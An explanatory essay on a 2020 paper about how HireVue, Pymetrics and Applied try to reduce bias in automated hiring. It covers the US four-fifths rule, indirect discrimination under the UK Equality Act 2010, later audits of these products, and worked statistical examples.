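# Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards on automated hiring tools and UK anti-discrimination law

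## The paper, its question and the legal terms it uses

Automated hiring systems are software that scores, ranks or filters job candidates, or helps people do so. Employers use them to target job advertisements, sort CVs, run online tests and analyse recorded interviews. The companies that sell them often promise fairness as well as speed, saying that software can avoid the prejudices of human recruiters. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What Does It Mean to “solve” the Problem of Discrimination in Hiring?*, examined that promise for three products used in the UK. HireVue scores recorded video interviews, Pymetrics scores how candidates play short games, and Applied hides candidates' identities and organises scoring by human reviewers. The authors asked how each company understood bias, what it did to reduce it, and whether methods built largely around American law could satisfy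 British law.

Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Lina Dencik were researchers at Cardiff University, and Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, was at Newcastle University. A European Research Council grant for the DATAJUSTICE project funded the two Cardiff researchers. The three posted a preprint in September 2019 and presented the work in January 2020 at FAT*, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where it won the award for best interdisciplinary paper. They wrote it before the UK left the European Union at the end of that month, while EU equality directives and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still bound the UK, and they noted that Brexit might change this.

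### The hiring funnel and the case for automating it

Recruitment works as a funnel with four stages. An employer builds a pool of candidates (sourcing), cuts it down to those worth interviewing (screening), interviews them, and decides who gets an offer (selection). Vendors sell software for every stage, from chatbots and targeted advertising at the start to background checks at the end. In practice the stages can overlap, since an employer can use a recorded interview, scored by software, to screen candidates. Much of the concern about bias is about screening, because a candidate rejected at that stage never meets a person who might have judged them differently.

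Vendors market automated hiring tools partly as a way to sift the thousands of online applications that some employers receive. They also argue that recruiters discriminate, often without meaning to, and that a company can test and correct software more easily than it can a manager. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) quotes one vendor's website: "AI bias is testable, hence fixable."

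The premise about human recruiters has good support in Britain, where researchers have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications. The sociologist Anthony Heath explains the method in the British Academy's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*. Typically, researchers send two or more applications for the same job, with the same education, qualifications and experience but different names, such as John Robinson and Ahmed Khan. If employers reply to Robinson more often, qualifications cannot explain the difference.

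Heath and Valentina Di Stasio applied in this way to nearly 3,200 real jobs, from software engineer to shop assistant, randomly varying the applicant's ethnic background. Minority applicants had to send 60% more applications than white British ones to get a positive response, according to Nuffield College's *New CSI report on ethnic minority job discrimination* (2019). Black Britons and people of South Asian origin, particularly those with a Pakistani background, faced heavy discrimination, at levels unchanged since the late 1960s and 1970s.

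An earlier experiment, which the Department for Work and Pensions publicised, sent three applications to each of 987 vacancies. Applicants with ethnic minority names had to send sixteen applications for every nine from an equally good white applicant, or about 78% more. The lower figure in the later study does not prove progress, because the two experiments covered different jobs and used different designs. In the earlier experiment, public sector employers, who usually required a standard application form, did not discriminate at this first stage, and the department suggested that standard forms might reduce discrimination elsewhere. Public employers may differ from private ones in other ways, so the form may not explain the whole difference, but it is a much cheaper remedy than machine learning.

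Both experiments cover only the employer's first reply, and neither tested software. They show that human screening in Britain treats equally qualified people unequally, but leave open whether an automated hiring system does any better. Software that learns from an employer's past decisions can repeat them. Amazon's developers found that an experimental recruitment tool consistently rated women's CVs lower, and the tool never got beyond development. Several years after the FAT* paper, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) surveyed the technical and legal research in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* and still found no answer to whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives, or which types can.

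### The legal terms

The main British anti-discrimination statute is the Equality Act 2010 (Northern Ireland has separate legislation). It lists nine protected characteristics, the traits on which an employer may not discriminate. These are sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership; social class is not included.

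An employer commits direct discrimination by treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, for instance by deducting points from every woman's score. The law rarely lets an employer justify this; age is the main exception. Indirect discrimination, which is harder to spot, occurs when an employer applies a rule to everyone that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

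Suppose a company rejects every applicant with a year-long gap in employment. The rule does not mention sex, but if more women than men in that field take career breaks, it will exclude more women, and the company will have to justify it. A scoring model can have the same effect even if its developer withholds every candidate's sex, because it may give lower scores to candidates with a feature that is more common among women.

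US law draws a similar distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Disparate treatment, the counterpart of direct discrimination, means treating candidates differently on one of those grounds. Disparate impact, the doctrine closest to indirect discrimination, covers a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others.

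In a disparate impact case, the candidate must first show that the employer's selection procedure produces a significant disparity. The employer can then argue that the procedure is valid, meaning that its results bear on job performance, and that the business needs it. The candidate can still win by identifying an alternative that would have served the employer about as well with less disparity.

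For the opening step, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. It appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued with other agencies. The rule uses selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who pass a stage, divided by the number who entered it. The four-fifths rule compares the extremes:

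ratio = lowest group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of disparate impact. Suppose 200 men and 150 women take an online test, and 100 men and 54 women pass. The men's selection rate is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50 and the women's is 54 ÷ 150 = 0.36. The ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72, so the test fails the rule. If 60 women had passed, their rate would have been 0.40 and the ratio exactly 0.80, so the test would have met the rule even though men would still have passed at a higher rate.

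A ratio below 0.80 does not by itself make an employer liable, because the employer can still defend the test as valid and necessary. But vendors have a strong reason to keep the ratio at 0.80 or higher, because doing so spares their buyers a legally rigorous validation study. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the Uniform Guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has a disparate impact.

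National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines, with effect from January 2027. By October 2026 the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not abolish disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

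### How the authors studied the products

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues chose prominent products in regular UK use whose makers had published something about how the products worked, which is unusual in the industry. The makers also had to claim that their products reduced bias. The researchers left out Thrive Map, another widely used British system, because they found no such claim for it.

Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards worked entirely from public material: patents, white papers, company web pages and recorded seminars. They also had the source code of the program Pymetrics used to test its models for bias, which the company had published. They ran a university job advertisement through a trial version of Applied's tool for spotting gendered language.

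Evidence of this kind shows what a company says it does. A patent describes a method that the company wants to protect but may never use in a product. The authors could not inspect the models employers were using or the data behind them, both of which varied from client to client. They also had no candidates' results from which to calculate selection rates themselves. They left research on employers' and candidates' experiences to future projects.

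They also did not test whether the products predict job performance, though they remarked that the benefit to employers was unclear. Predicting performance is a separate matter from avoiding bias. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would select every group at about the same rate over enough applicants, but it would not help the employer identify who could do the job.

### The American companion study

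Raghavan and colleagues presented a broader study at the same conference, and each paper cites the other. The team of four, from Cornell University and Microsoft Research, included Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy. They narrowed 322 recruitment companies to 18 that used algorithms to assess candidates at the screening stage. In April 2019 they exhaustively searched each vendor's website, including its white papers and webinars. Fifteen of the 18 mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or disparate impact in relation to their own assessments. Three vendors, HireVue, Pymetrics and PredictiveHire, cited the four-fifths rule. All the vendors that made concrete claims aimed for equal outcomes between groups.

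The British team covered fewer products in more depth, and included Applied, which is not among the 18 vendors in the American paper. The American team recorded Thrive Map as mentioning bias, while the British team said that it made no claim to mitigate bias. Both can be right, because the American count included vendors that mentioned only the bias of human recruiters. The British paper cites the American one for the point that most such systems come from the US, but exactly half of the 18 vendors were based there. That sample was restricted to companies with English-language websites, and neither team had figures on market share.

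Even from a US standpoint, Raghavan and colleagues warned against conflating the four-fifths rule with discrimination. An assessment can satisfy the rule and still be worse at ranking the members of one group than those of another, which psychologists call differential validity. The rule also has no clear equivalent for software that ranks candidates instead of passing or failing them.

They did see one way US law might push employers towards de-biasing, which means changing a model's inputs, training or outputs to reduce differences between groups. If a vendor can shrink a disparity at trivial cost and with little loss of accuracy, a rejected candidate could argue that the employer should have used the de-biased model as an alternative. That argument depends on how US lawsuits are structured. The UK paper examined whether the same techniques help an employer in a British tribunal.

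### What the authors claimed

The firmest of the paper's three legal claims is that UK law does not use the US four-fifths rule. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues wrote that hard statistical standards for proving or disproving bias "do not seem formally to exist" in UK statute or case law. On this view, a vendor that reports a ratio above 0.80 has met a US benchmark but has not yet addressed whether its product complies with UK law. The authors did not allege that any of the three products broke UK law.

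They argued separately that the UK defence of justification is hard to code. An employer can defend a disadvantageous rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and a tribunal weighs the circumstances of the case to decide whether it is. The authors found it "hard to imagine" how a developer could write proportionality or legitimacy into a hiring tool. They thought training a model on past judgments would not help either, because the judgments would not contain the individual policy considerations that influence courts and tribunals.

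Their claim about data protection was more tentative. The GDPR gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them, and a candidate can use those rights without first proving discrimination. The authors suggested that this "might" discourage bias in automated hiring systems more easily than equality law. They also thought it plausible that EU law already prohibited hiring by software alone, but saw a practical obstacle in that very few employers seemed to make hiring decisions without any human involvement.

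## What the vendors' documents show about their de-biasing methods

HireVue and Pymetrics train models to find candidates who resemble an employer's successful staff, then test the models for differences between groups. Applied leaves the scoring to people but changes how they do it. The companies' patents and publications describe these methods in some detail, but contain much less evidence of how well the methods work.

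### Pymetrics

Pymetrics candidates play short games adapted from psychology experiments. The software uses each player's choices, speed and accuracy to measure traits such as memory and attitude to risk, about 80 in all according to InfoQ (2018). The employer's current staff play the same games, and the employer identifies its top performers. According to the company's patent application, *Systems and Methods for Data-Driven Identification of Talent* (Polli and Yoo, 2019), a model then compares each candidate's traits with those of the top performers and produces a fit score, and the employer can move the cut-off between a match and a non-match.

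Such a model can be built on data from very few employees. In one of the application's examples, a client had 22 employees play the games and classed four of them as top performers. The model picked out all four but wrongly added two others, so it classified 20 of the 22 correctly, or 91%. A rule that labelled nobody a top performer would have been right about 18 of them, or 82%. The 91% was also measured on the employees used to build the model, not on new candidates.

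In a sample of 179 people, Polli and Yoo found no statistically significant differences in fit scores between four age bands (29 and under, 30–34, 35–39, and 40 and over), between women and men, or among eight racial categories. No individual game showed a significant difference by race, but the application reports 17 by age or sex, one of which its table lists twice. For instance, women took fewer risks than men in a balloon game, and older players took longer over each correct move in a puzzle called the Tower of London. These differences may not carry over to the fit score, because the model may give those measures little weight.

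A test can find "no significant difference" between two groups even when the gap is large, if the sample is small. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call the gap significant if that probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. Suppose 50% of men and 36% of women pass a hiring test, a gap that breaks the four-fifths rule. With 50 men and 50 women, the p-value is about 0.16, so the gap is not significant. With 500 of each, the same gap gives a p-value far below 0.001.

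A sample of 179 people spread over eight racial categories could easily miss an important gap between groups. Polli and Yoo also tested models for four jobs at one client on 962 people from the company's database, only 52 of whom were African American. For two of the four jobs, the p-value for ethnicity was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, since a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Pymetrics' testing software, *audit-AI*, which the company released as open source in 2018, reports both the size of a gap and its significance. A developer supplies the model's results and each person's group, and the program checks the results against the four-fifths rule and runs several significance tests. It can repeat the checks at different cut-offs and look for differences between regions or over time. These functions measure a model's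 results but do not change the model.

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues made a slip when they explained the four-fifths rule. In their example, an employer hires 350 people from group A, 320 from group B and 330 from group C. They divided 320 by 350 to get 0.91 and concluded that the procedure met the rule. But these are numbers of people hired, not selection rates, so the calculation holds only if equal numbers from each group applied. If 700 people from A, 1,000 from B and 660 from C had applied, the selection rates would be 0.50, 0.32 and 0.50, and the ratio would be 0.64, well below the required 0.8. The problem does not arise in the audit-AI documentation, where each of the four groups has 1,000 members. The slip does not affect the paper's legal argument.

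### HireVue

When the paper appeared, HireVue scored recorded video interviews and games. The software could use what candidates said, how they sounded and how they looked on camera. HireVue and the client first chose a measure of job success and questions meant to reveal relevant qualities. The software extracted features from the answers, and a model learned which features were associated with success.

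In HireVue's main de-biasing method, developers compared the groups' selection rates. If the model broke the four-fifths rule, they removed the features responsible, retrained the model and tested it again. HireVue gives the example of a company whose best technical support staff tend to speak slowly. If slow speech is also more common among men, a model that scores it highly will favour men, so the developers remove speaking speed from the inputs. They then have to test again because the retrained model may rely more on another feature that differs between men and women, such as pitch.

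Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues noted that HireVue did not explain how it would discover the link between slow speech and sex. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by ORCAA, a consultancy that audited HireVue, partly explains how. HireVue checked each variable for correlation with race, gender and age, and left out those that were highly correlated and "not very predictive" of the job-related outcome. It could therefore keep a feature that was strongly linked to sex but also predicted success well, like slow speech in its own example. HireVue would then have to detect the feature's effect in the later test of the whole model.

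The paper also describes a way of finding proxies, features that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. The developer hides the group labels and performance data, then runs a clustering algorithm to sort candidates into clusters with similar features. If one cluster is mostly women and another mostly men, the remaining features carry information about sex, and the developer can look for the ones responsible. Finding no such split is less informative, because clustering picks up the broadest similarities between people and can miss a combination of features from which a model could still infer someone's sex.

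The paper attributes this method to a HireVue patent, *Model-driven evaluator bias detection*, but the patent uses clustering to detect bias in human interviewers. The software groups candidates by traits such as accent, skin tone and the spacing of facial features, then checks whether an interviewer's ratings favour one group. Applying the same technique to the scoring model's inputs makes sense, but the patent is poor evidence that HireVue did so.

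A separate HireVue patent application changes what the model minimises during training. Training normally reduces the model's total error, the distance between predicted and actual performance. If most of the examples come from one group, that group's errors dominate the total. Larsen and Taylor (2017), in *Performance Model Adverse Impact Correction*, proposed averaging the error within each group and adding up the averages:

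corrected error = E_A + E_B + E_C + …

Here E_A is the average error for group A, and the other terms are the averages for the other groups. Suppose the data cover 900 majority candidates with an average error of 0.1 and 100 minority candidates with an average error of 0.4. The ordinary pooled error is (900 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4) ÷ 1,000 = 0.13, while the corrected error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Halving the minority group's error to 0.2 cuts the pooled error by 15%, to 0.11, and the corrected error by 40%, to 0.3. Training on the corrected error therefore puts much more weight on reducing errors for minority candidates.

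Equal weight does not guarantee equal accuracy, because average errors of 0.1 and 0.4 add up to the same total as 0.25 and 0.25. A deeper problem is that the data can itself reflect discrimination. In Larsen and Taylor's opening example, a company gives minority salespeople worse sales regions, which lowers their recorded sales. A model that predicted those sales perfectly would have no error, with or without the correction, and would still rank minority candidates lower.

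The application's other device, a penalty, deals with selection rates directly. The training software adds a fixed amount to the error if the model breaks the four-fifths rule, and nothing if it does not:

penalty = p_m if the model breaks the rule; 0 otherwise

Larsen and Taylor suggest setting the penalty, p_m, as high as 100, 1,000 or even infinity if the user cannot tolerate a violation. But neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which works poorly with a penalty that stays constant until the ratio reaches 0.80 and then disappears. In gradient descent, the software works out how a small change to each setting would affect the error, then moves the settings in the direction that reduces it. A model with a ratio of 0.60 gets the same penalty as one with 0.79, so small improvements do not reduce the penalty and the software cannot use it to choose a direction.

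Whether this defeats the method depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model. Larsen and Taylor list deep learning, regression, support vector machines, genetic programming and decision trees as possible techniques but do not name an optimiser. Genetic programming does not need a gradient, because it compares whole models and can discard those that incur the penalty. A developer could also train several models in the usual way and use the penalty to choose between them. To use gradient descent, the developer would need to replace the step function with a smoother one.

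Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues raised a different objection, that adding many penalty terms weakens each one and can stop training from settling on a solution. They also found no validation reports for the method. The US patent office granted Larsen and Taylor's patent, *Performance model adverse impact correction*, in October 2019.

### Applied

Applied, the British product, leaves scoring to human reviewers. Its software first checks a job advertisement for gendered language. When applications arrive, it hides candidates' identities and removes information that directly or indirectly reveals their group. Applied also recommends splitting each application into chunks, so that a reviewer compares all the candidates' answers to one question instead of reading one application from start to finish. It suggests shuffling the chunks and having more than one person score each. This should make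 one strong or weak answer less likely to affect a reviewer's view of the rest.

Applied collects demographic data separately and charts how each group fares at each stage, so the employer can look for stages where one group drops out. The charts can also show how far reviewers agree. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards found no formal significance tests and no use of the four-fifths rule. The employer therefore has to judge by eye whether a gap is due to chance, which is hard when a vacancy attracts few applicants. Even with names hidden, reviewers still see how candidates word their answers, and the researchers cite evidence that candidates' language can reveal their social class and affect their chances of an interview.

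### The technical criticisms and the vendors' reply

The paper's most basic technical criticism concerns the "best performers" the models learn from. If an employer has promoted or praised staff unfairly, a model trained to find similar people will reproduce that unfairness. Adjusting the model until groups pass at similar rates does not correct the definition of a good employee. Pymetrics (2023) came close to conceding this in a white paper that attributed bias in AI to the human behaviour or biased data it learns from.

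Developers also cannot tell whether a model wrongly rejects good candidates from one group more often than from another, because employers do not find out how rejected candidates would have performed. Selection rates show only what share of each group was selected.

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues also objected that the vendors tested one characteristic at a time. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 black men and 60 black women pass. Men and women each pass at a rate of 50%, as do white and black candidates, so the ratio of pass rates is 1.0 for both sex and race. Yet white women and black men pass only two-thirds as often as white men and black women.

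Disability and social class were missing from the vendors' examples and validation tests, according to the paper. Larsen and Taylor do, however, mention disability and socio-economic status among the characteristics that software might identify, though they report no test results for either. Disability would be hard to handle in this way because it covers many different conditions and many candidates do not disclose theirs.

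In a joint paper, Trindel and Polli of Pymetrics and Glazebrook of Applied argued that traditional hiring is already failing women and ethnic minorities. They wrote that technology is no "silver bullet", but that well-designed tools can reduce discrimination. The British experiments with fictitious applications support their claim about traditional hiring. Showing that these products do better would require comparing how each group fares under human and automated screening for the same jobs.

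In its patent application, Pymetrics compared its software with human screening by the share of selected applicants who received job offers. One company's CV review selected 94 of 235 applicants for interview, and eight received offers (8.5%). The software selected 28, of whom five received offers (17.9%). The comparison suggests that the software could save interviewers' time, but it does not break the results down by demographic group. The hiring company also decided who received offers, so the exercise measured agreement with that company's own preferences.

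### Audits with inside access

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports what researchers from Northeastern University found when they examined Pymetrics' unpublished source code and data in summer 2020. Pymetrics typically built a model from games played by 50 to 100 strong performers and a comparison group from its database. It then searched for the combination of features that predicted best with the least bias. It tested the model on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, with equal shares from each group. The model had to reach a ratio of 0.80 at two cut-offs, one passing the top half of scores and the other the top 30%. If no model met this requirement, Pymetrics did not deploy one.

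The auditors confirmed that Pymetrics' code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two genders and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use those characteristics as inputs. They tried to get a biased model through the tests by feeding in manipulated employee data, and failed. The software did not stop a careless developer from uploading an untested model, but Pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

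The audit also casts doubt on the patent application's finding that no game differed by race. Using data on thousands of players, Wilson and colleagues compared 64 features of play between pairs of racial groups and found significant differences in 112 comparisons, or 17.5%. The patent application's tests, on roughly 290 to 350 people per game, had found none. The two studies used different tests, but the contrast is consistent with the earlier samples being too small. The finished model that the auditors examined still met the four-fifths rule.

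Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four of the 2021 paper's eight authors, including Polli, were its employees. As precautions, the auditors received all the money before delivering their findings, published the contract and kept the final say over the text. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed a section on model training from a separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, at the company's request, though the joint paper includes a version of it.

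The audit's agreed scope matters more than its funding. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups tested, and not to examine combinations such as black women. They did not study whether the games predict job performance, or how the company retested models on real applicants. They also could not establish whether the past players used for testing resembled the people applying for a given job. About 40% of those players came from the US, so a model that passes when tested on them may not pass with a British employer's applicants. The audit gives good grounds to believe that Pymetrics did what it said, but it does not answer the paper's main criticisms.

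The HireVue audit was less thorough. ORCAA, led by the data scientist and author Cathy O'Neil, interviewed staff and outside groups and reviewed HireVue's documents in April and May 2020. It looked only at ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career candidates. In the case it studied, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed those in between. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but accepted HireVue's word that it had made the promised improvements.

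ORCAA reported that HireVue would withhold a model if the gap between groups was both large and statistically significant. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue would advise clients not to use the assessment to reject people. This is more lenient than the process the FAT* paper described, in which a model is retrained until no bias appears. ORCAA also checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers did well at work. If the reviewers shared a bias, a model that matched them closely would reproduce it.

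In a press release, HireVue called the graduate assessment that ORCAA audited "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, because it had asked HireVue for a challenging one.

### The products since 2020

On 12 January 2021, HireVue published the audit and announced that it would stop analysing candidates' faces. The campaign group EPIC (2021), which had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's methods a year earlier, reported the news as an end to "facial recognition". HireVue had already dropped visual analysis from new assessments in early 2020. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company said that visual data added little now that its language analysis had improved. ORCAA's report shows that older models kept their visual features until their annual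 review.

HireVue continues to score interviews by algorithm. According to one of its help pages, still online in 2026, the assessment analyses about 25,000 data points and compares candidates with top performers in the same job. HireVue adds that "only language-based data is scored", but the same page also refers to how candidates speak, so it is unclear whether any vocal features still count.

Harver, another assessment company, now owns the Pymetrics games. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) examined the company's bias testing again, under a city law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. In 2026 Harver sells the games for recruitment and for moving existing staff into new roles, and advertises them as "validated for fairness across gender, ethnicity, and socioeconomic status", which would fill one of the gaps the paper identified.

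The paper's account of Applied's methods is harder to update. It describes the platform as it was in 2019, when people did all the scoring, and the company may have changed the platform since.

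## Why passing the US four-fifths rule does not settle a UK discrimination claim

The vendors' bias tests calculate a ratio of selection rates. An employment tribunal hearing a discrimination claim against a British employer might look at similar figures, but it would apply section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, which contains no numerical threshold. A rejected candidate has to identify the employer's rule and show that it puts the candidate and others who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then try to justify the rule.

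### The section 19 test

The Act calls the employer's rule a "provision, criterion or practice". For an automated hiring system, this could be the score a candidate needs to reach the next stage, or the requirement to take the assessment at all. According to the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), indirect discrimination can also occur when a policy would disadvantage someone if the employer applied it. A candidate with a stammer who gives up after learning that software will score a recorded interview may therefore have a claim, but will not appear in the vendor's selection rates.

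The tribunal then needs a comparison pool made up of the people the rule affects, for better or worse. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues base their account of this step on the Act's Employment Code of Practice, issued by the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which oversees compliance with the Act. The people with and without the characteristic must be in similar enough circumstances for a fair comparison. For an online test, the natural pool is everyone who took it for that job. Pymetrics tested its models on past players instead, so its ratios help to predict what will happen in a British employer's pool but do not measure it.

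To assess particular disadvantage, the Code suggests comparing two proportions (paragraph 4.21):

x = share of people in the pool without the characteristic whom the rule disadvantages

y = share of people in the pool with the characteristic whom the rule disadvantages

The Code does not fix how far apart x and y must be. Under paragraph 4.22, that depends on context, including the size of the pool and the numbers behind the proportions. A woman's claim can succeed even if most women pass the test, and a claimant does not always need statistics.

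A claimant does not have to explain what caused a gap in pass rates between groups. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had failed a promotion test disproportionately often, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to prove the reason. This matters for candidates assessed by a machine-learning model, because even its developer may struggle to explain a gap.

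If the claimant gets this far, the employer must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Under paragraph 4.29 of the Code, the aim should be lawful, non-discriminatory in itself and a "real, objective consideration". Efficiency may qualify, but an employer whose only aim is to cut costs cannot expect to succeed. Many employers buy hiring software to save recruiters' time, so they would need evidence that it also helps them choose suitable people.

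### Two worked examples

Suppose two employers use a scored test. One has 2,000 applicants and the other has 20.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Women who pass | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Four-fifths rule | Met | Not met |
| Men rejected (x) | 10% | 50% |
| Women rejected (y) | 25% | 70% |

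The large employer meets the US rule, but its test rejects women 2.5 times as often as men. With 2,000 applicants, chance is not a credible explanation for the gap. A tribunal could well find a particular disadvantage to women, and the employer would then have to justify the test.

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its figures are weak evidence of discrimination. If eight passes were assigned at random among ten men and ten women, a gap at least this wide would appear about 65% of the time. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. A claimant here would need other evidence, such as results from the same test at other employers.

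A ratio of pass rates can hide large differences when most people pass. If 99% of men and 80% of women passed, the ratio would be 0.81, even though women failed 20 times as often. Comparing rejection rates can hide large differences when few people pass. If a test passed 10% of men and 5% of women, the rejection rates of 90% and 95% would look similar, even though men were twice as likely to pass. Looking at both pass and rejection rates avoids these mistakes.

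The comparison of proportions comes from *Seymour-Smith*, a challenge to a rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. When the rule took effect in 1985, about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The women's rate was 0.89 of the men's, which is above four-fifths. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still held by a majority that the rule had a sufficiently adverse effect on women, partly because the gap had persisted for years. The government won because it could justify the rule. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues credit the statistical approach to the EU's Court of Justice, which had ruled on the case in 1999, but they cite the House of Lords judgment.

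### Can a developer code proportionality?

The four-fifths rule can be written in one line of code, but Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues called proportionality an "open textured" concept, meaning that nobody can list in advance every factor that might matter in a case or say how a tribunal would rank them. They also doubted that there were enough judgments to train a model on, even setting aside the policy considerations that judgments leave out.

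Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards are right that no developer can build a hiring tool that is guaranteed to be lawful, because whether a test is proportionate depends on the job, the employer's reasons, the size of the disadvantage and the alternatives available. Better software for reading court judgments would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to gather the evidence about that employer.

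A developer can still help an employer prepare for a tribunal's decision without automating that decision. Suppose one model predicts performance slightly better than another but rejects twice as many women. The developer can report both results, and the employer can decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the disadvantage to women and record why. Employment lawyers routinely do this kind of work, and software can supply much of the evidence.

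The argument also applies to the justification stage in US law, where the employer must show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, notes the EEOC's observation that the statute defines neither phrase. A developer could not code business necessity any more than proportionality. The paper therefore compares the numerical first step of the US test with the discretionary final step of the British one.

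### How different the two laws are

Passing the four-fifths rule is not a safe harbour under the Uniform Guidelines either. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers. An American agency applying the guidelines carefully could therefore have reached the same view as a British tribunal on both worked examples.

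Much of the contrast is between vendors' practice and the law in either country. Vendors treat the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, as a target because meeting it spares their American buyers a validation study. The Office of Legal Counsel counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for such a study, depending on its type. A British employer gets no equivalent exemption by passing.

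Under US law, the candidate has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, whereas under UK law the employer has to prove proportionality, which includes showing that less discriminatory means would not have achieved the aim. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII would widen this difference, because it would require a US employer to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

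British law also gives disabled candidates claims that do not depend on comparing selection rates. Section 15 of the Equality Act covers unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability, unless the employer can justify it or could not reasonably have known about the disability. If software marks down long pauses caused by a stammer, the candidate does not need data on other people who stammer to bring a claim. Employers must also make reasonable adjustments, such as offering another form of interview.

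Since January 2024, section 19A has extended indirect discrimination to people who do not share the disadvantaged group's characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage. If an employer rejects everyone with a year-long career gap, and this disadvantages women, a man who took a year off to look after his children may also be able to claim. However, section 14, which would let a black woman claim direct discrimination because of the combination of race and sex, was still not in force in April 2026.

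In its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (November 2020), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, reached the same basic conclusion as the paper. It said that UK law does not include the four-fifths rule and called the rule "not a meaningful test" of discrimination by UK standards. Many software providers the CDEI studied used the rule, and the UK's data protection regulator later found vendors still using it. The CDEI was right about the 0.80 threshold but too dismissive of the underlying figures, since a tribunal following the Code could start from the same numbers of passes and rejections.

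Narrowing the gap between groups should still lower an employer's legal risk in the UK. A smaller gap makes a particular disadvantage harder to prove, and a record of testing alternative models can help the employer show proportionality. This benefit applies only to indirect discrimination claims and to the groups the vendor tested, and it depends on the employer's applicants resembling the people in the test.

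### When a biased model discriminates directly

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues gave direct discrimination one sentence, calling it rare nowadays. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth made the main scholarly challenge to that view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022). They argued that lawyers had been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, and that some of it meets the legal definition of direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify.

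An employer can discriminate directly without meaning to. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated because its criterion was based on sex.

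A model can rely on a similar criterion, for example by deducting points from CVs that mention a women's college. Only women lose points this way, even though most women never attended such a college. If this is direct discrimination, the employer has no defence to a claim by a woman rejected because of her college, even if men and women pass at the same rate.

Most features match a protected characteristic less closely. In HireVue's example, slow speech is more common among men, but many women speak slowly and many men do not, so a model that rewards slow speech looks like indirect discrimination. The difficult cases fall between direct and indirect discrimination, when several innocuous features together let a model predict someone's sex or ethnicity almost perfectly.

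*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), by Hilde Weerts and the same three authors, addresses this problem with a focus on EU law. It proposes a test with two requirements. The first, proxy capacity, is that a feature or combination of features can stand in for the protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, is that the model actually uses it that way to reach its decisions. The second requirement matters because a model may contain enough information to infer someone's sex without that information affecting the score.

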